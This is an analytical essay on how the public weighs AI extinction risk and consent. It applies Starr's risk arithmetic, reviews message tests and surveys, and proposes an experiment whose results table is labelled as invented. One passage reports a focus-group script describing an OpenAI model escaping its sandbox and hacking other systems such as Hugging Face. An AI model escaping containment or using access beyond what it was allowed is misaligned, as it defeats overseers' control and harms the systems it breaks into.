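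### Starr's arithmetic applied to AI

A campaigner might want to apply Starr's factor of 1,000 without considering the psychology. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing a person within 30 years, with the same risk each year. Her chance of surviving all 30 years is 0.9, so her chance of surviving each year is the 30th root of 0.9, or about 0.9965. Her risk of death is therefore about 0.35% a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 4 in 10 million per hour.

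To judge whether people would accept this, the campaigner needs to know how much voluntary and involuntary risk they accept now. Starr's yardstick, a risk of death from disease of about 1 in a million per hour, can serve as an estimate of the voluntary level. If people accept roughly that much risk when they choose it, his factor of 1,000 implies that they accept about 1 in a billion per hour when they don't.

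The table compares several estimates of the risk from AI with these two levels.

| Chance of death from AI | Deaths per 10 million person-hours | Compared with the voluntary level | Compared with the involuntary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in 30 years | 2 | 0.2 times | 200 times |
| 10% in 30 years | 4 | 0.4 times | 400 times |
| 25% in 30 years | 11 | 1.1 times | 1,100 times |
| 10% in 10 years | 12 | 1.2 times | 1,200 times |

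On these figures, a 10% risk over 30 years would be acceptable to people who had chosen it and 400 times too high for people who hadn't. This result is very useful to a campaigner, and it changes little with whichever expert's estimate she uses, but it depends heavily on her other assumptions.

One assumption is that AI brings no unusual benefit. Starr's factor applies only to activities of equal benefit. Under his cube law, people would accept 400 times the risk for about 7.4 times the benefit. Otway and Cohen fitted a sixth power to his data points for involuntary risks, and under that law 2.7 times the benefit would be enough. An AI company that expects its systems to cure most diseases could easily claim a benefit that large, and nobody has the figures to refute it.

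The accepted level of involuntary risk varies with the benefit, so 1 in a billion is not a limit for all such risks. Starr's own chart put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, although their hourly risk was only just below the risk from disease. By the standard of cars, AI at 4 in 10 million per hour would be acceptable even as an imposed risk.

Measuring risk per hour also understates the danger of AI relative to driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day, at a risk of 1 in a million per hour, has a yearly risk of about 0.04%. The risk from AI would apply at every hour of the day, and at 0.35% a year it would be about ten times greater. People deciding whether they can live with a danger may care more about the yearly total.

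Another problem is that the 10% is an expert's guess. Otway and Cohen pointed out that accident records show the actual level of risk, but not how large people thought it was when they accepted it. With AI the problem is reversed, because there are opinions about the risk but no record of deaths. Dividing an expert's guess by a death rate gives a precise-looking answer that is no more reliable than the guess.

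Even a correct death rate would not show whether a risk could cause extinction. In one hypothetical case, AI kills 800 million of the world's 8 billion people separately over the next 30 years, through bad medical advice, crashes and crime. In another, there is a 90% chance that AI kills nobody and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Starr's measure, expected deaths per person-hour, is the same in both cases. Some people might prefer the second case because most likely nobody would die, but only that case could leave no survivors and no later generations.

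Starr's method also relies on trial and error. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the error, so no society's records could show that it had accepted such a risk and later changed its mind. Applied to AI, his arithmetic is a vivid way to express the complaint about consent, but it isn't evidence that the public shares the complaint.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

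Tests of actual messages are better evidence of what people think, although they were designed to answer other questions. In July and August 2026 Engagious, a focus group firm, played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

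This fits the prediction that demand for regulation can rise without a higher estimate of the danger. But Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it didn't compare a script that mentioned consent with one that left it out. One of the six policies would give citizens more control over decisions about data centres. Its popularity would tell us little about whether people expect to be asked about superintelligence, though, because a data centre has neighbours who could refuse it, as Ignace could have refused the waste repository.

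*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) offers a possible reason why people want rules without fearing catastrophe. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to survey questions depend on one another. In this model, support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people judged current policy, including the European Union's, to be adequate. So someone who learns that companies don't need permission to build a powerful system might decide that the rules are too weak, even if their view of AI's dangers hasn't changed. The result is less informative than it sounds, though, because believing that the rules are too weak is close to wanting stricter ones.

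An argument about the danger itself can raise people's estimates of the risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then discussed his case with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

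| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The change in the median looks larger than the change in the mean because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move by a whole range at a time. 61% of the audience didn't change their estimate. The table also can't show whether the talk affected estimates more than priorities, because 93% agreed beforehand. Agreement could therefore rise by at most seven points, while the estimates could change much more.

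The design also makes it hard to tell how much the talk persuaded people. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel they should give a higher number. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to the end. Both surveys told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who expected regulation to prevent a disaster could still give a high estimate.

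*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had comparison groups and many more participants. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain each read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

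The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. Five alarming headlines had only a small effect, so a single sentence about consent may have an even smaller one, which a researcher would need a large sample to detect.

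Hoes and Gilardi's capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After the first experiment, they realised that this wording might combine likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions. A test of consent messages also needs to measure different reactions separately.

### Dread or disbelief

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The researchers used these answers to place all the messages on a single scale. Messages about jobs scored highest, those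 about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

This result doesn't clearly support the prediction about dread. Another message about extinction may add little because people already dread it, or because they don't believe in the danger, and other evidence favours disbelief. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought an existential catastrophe less likely than everyday harms from AI, and thought AI less capable of causing one. They rated the impact of the two about the same, but the scale may explain that, because someone who rates mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

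Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure differently. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers nobody has experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. Their messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which would be odd if any mention of mass death put people off. People know that such weapons exist and what they do, so familiarity may explain the difference better than a fear of death.

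The bottom-ranked messages may still have moved people, because every respondent had to call something the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. With only three messages on each theme, a single badly worded one could also pull down the theme's score. The average for mental health, for example, rose to zero (neither liked nor disliked on balance) when the researchers left out a line about an AI therapist that had scored very poorly.

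Engagious saw disbelief weaken when it changed the evidence in its script. In July, it cited warnings of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the effect "sizable".

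That resembles Slovic's account of Three Mile Island, in which people treated one accident as a warning of others. The two scripts aren't cleanly comparable, because different groups heard them and Engagious made other changes between them. The August script, for instance, admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the results suggest that many people need to find a catastrophe plausible before they care about it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fiction has little reason to be angry that nobody asked their permission to build it. Contrary to the prediction, then, a consent message may work best on people who already take the danger seriously.

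The Harvard survey does not support the prediction. People who started with high estimates of the danger were about as likely to change them as people who started with low ones. The biggest difference was between newcomers and the well informed. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, compared with none of the ten self-described experts. This suggests that a message has less effect on people who have heard it before, whatever they think of the danger. By the same reasoning, a complaint about consent might have more effect on someone who has never considered the matter than on someone who has followed the debate for years.

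### People who use AI

Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group of keen AI users, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who seem to contradict the prediction about people who value the technology. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their answers. The Tech-Positive Urbanites were more willing than average to trust AI with their finances or with mentoring their children. But they were also much more worried than average about what AI would do to their jobs, and twice as likely to say that AI could soon do almost everything they did at work.

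However, the researchers singled out this group and four others partly because their members were worried about AI or thought it might affect their jobs, and were likely to take political action. We would therefore expect the group to be worried. It shows that a person can both like AI and fear it, but it doesn't show that liking AI makes no difference to how people respond to a warning. To test that, we would need to know how worried keen users are across all 20 groups.

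Workers who worry about being replaced by AI didn't choose that risk, since their employer would decide whether to replace them. A campaigner could appeal to them by saying that people choose to use AI but have no choice about what companies build next.

Another result from Engagious supports the prediction. In July, the claim that AI makes people stupider did badly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* stupider. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which replaced it in August, did much better. Users may have rejected the first claim because it criticised a choice they had made, although people's usual optimism about themselves would produce the same response. They were willing to believe that AI harms children's education.

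*Understanding support for AI regulation* found another difference between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity. Among those who saw an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on the policy's content and less on ideology. The paper describes attitudes among those who saw a risk as more emotional and ideological. If so, an angry complaint about consent should be more persuasive to people who already see AI as a risk, while enthusiasts may want to hear exactly what a law would require. These findings are correlations from a survey, and none of the respondents had heard either argument.

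### Whom people blame

Many people distrust AI companies before any campaigner speaks to them. In the five-country survey, 42% believed developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they do. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that respondents saw AI and technological change as "something that happens to them". This resembles the complaint about consent, and it partly answers the worry that people mention involuntariness only when a researcher asks them to rate it. A man in Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only money in AI and want to put it into everything.

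People don't always blame others for a risk they never chose. Jobs was the most effective theme in the message test, but people in focus groups seldom linked politics to the threat to their own jobs. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A woman who thinks this way may fear losing her job without being angry at anyone. A consent message might change her mind by pointing out that particular companies decided to build the system that threatens her job. Her anger would then rise, but her estimate of the danger would stay the same.

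Some people who are angry at companies also distrust the government to regulate them. Engagious' conservative participants accepted specific safety rules but disliked "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. A campaigner who says only that companies acted without permission may persuade such people that something is wrong, but not that a law would fix it.

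### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these tests varied only a probability or only whether people had been asked for their consent. There seems to be no published experiment on AI that varies consent alone, though a campaign group may have run one privately. The closest is probably *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), in which respondents read short descriptions of the use of AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some descriptions drew attention to both the benefits and problems such as dependence on the system or difficulty contesting its decisions. The researchers then measured respondents' sense of control, trust in government and willingness to hand the tasks over to AI.

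That experiment concerns perceived control rather than consent, but its method would suit both. Researchers could describe an invented country where a company wants to build a very powerful AI system. Some readers would learn that independent experts put the chance of it killing everyone at 1%, and others at 20%. Within each group, some would read that the company had started work without asking the public, others that voters had approved the project in a referendum, and the rest nothing about permission. Each reader would see one of these six versions, chosen at random.

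Everything else would have to stay the same. Every version should promise the same benefits and state that nobody in the country can escape the danger, so that readers don't think the referendum would let them opt out. Each should also state that the same inspectors had checked the company's safety work and found it equally careful, so that the lack of a vote doesn't make the project sound more dangerous.

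Without the version that doesn't mention permission, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between the other two arose because being ignored made people angry or because having voted calmed them down. Researchers should also ask how each reader would have voted. If those who would have voted no are as angry after a referendum as people whom nobody asked, democratic consent has not resolved their complaint.

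After reading, people would estimate the chance of catastrophe, rate how risky the project seemed, and give the highest chance they would accept before stopping it. Suppose readers of the 1% version estimate the chance at 2% on average, with or without a referendum. If they would accept up to 1% after a referendum but only 0.1% without one, consent has changed their tolerance but not their estimate. Researchers should ask the questions in random order, because people who have just expressed anger may raise their estimates to justify it. They should also ask whether readers are angry and, if so, whether at the company, the government or nobody in particular.

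The next table uses invented results to show how the experiment would test whether a complaint about consent makes the number matter less to readers. Each figure is the share of readers who want the project stopped.

| Version of the message | 1% chance | 20% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about permission | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Nobody asked, if people then care less about the number | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
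| Nobody asked, if the complaint simply adds to the danger | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Nobody asked, if people resent it more when the danger is greater | 45% | 80% | 35 points |

A test that used only the 20% version would find that the complaint increased opposition in all three cases, so a campaigner could not learn from it whether she needs to mention a number. She could learn this from a test that used both probabilities, because the complaint works about as well without a frightening number in the first case but needs one in the last.

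The experiment would have to be large. If the complaint changes people's answers by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the official's conduct did in the solvent experiment, researchers would need around 500 readers, half of whom see the complaint, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a difference of that size between the complaint's effect at 1% and its effect at 20% would take about 2,000 readers, or about 8,000 if the difference were half as large. Including the referendum versions would increase these numbers by half.

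To test the predictions about dread and about people who value AI, researchers would need to ask readers how they feel about AI and how much they use it before showing them any message. They could also repeat the experiment with a milder danger, such as a system that wrongly refuses people loans. If a complaint about consent increased opposition to the loan system but not to an AI that could kill everyone, that would be the first direct evidence that such complaints add little opposition when people already dread the danger. A month later, researchers could offer all the readers the chance to write to their representative, since a reader who is angry about an invented country may do nothing about her own.
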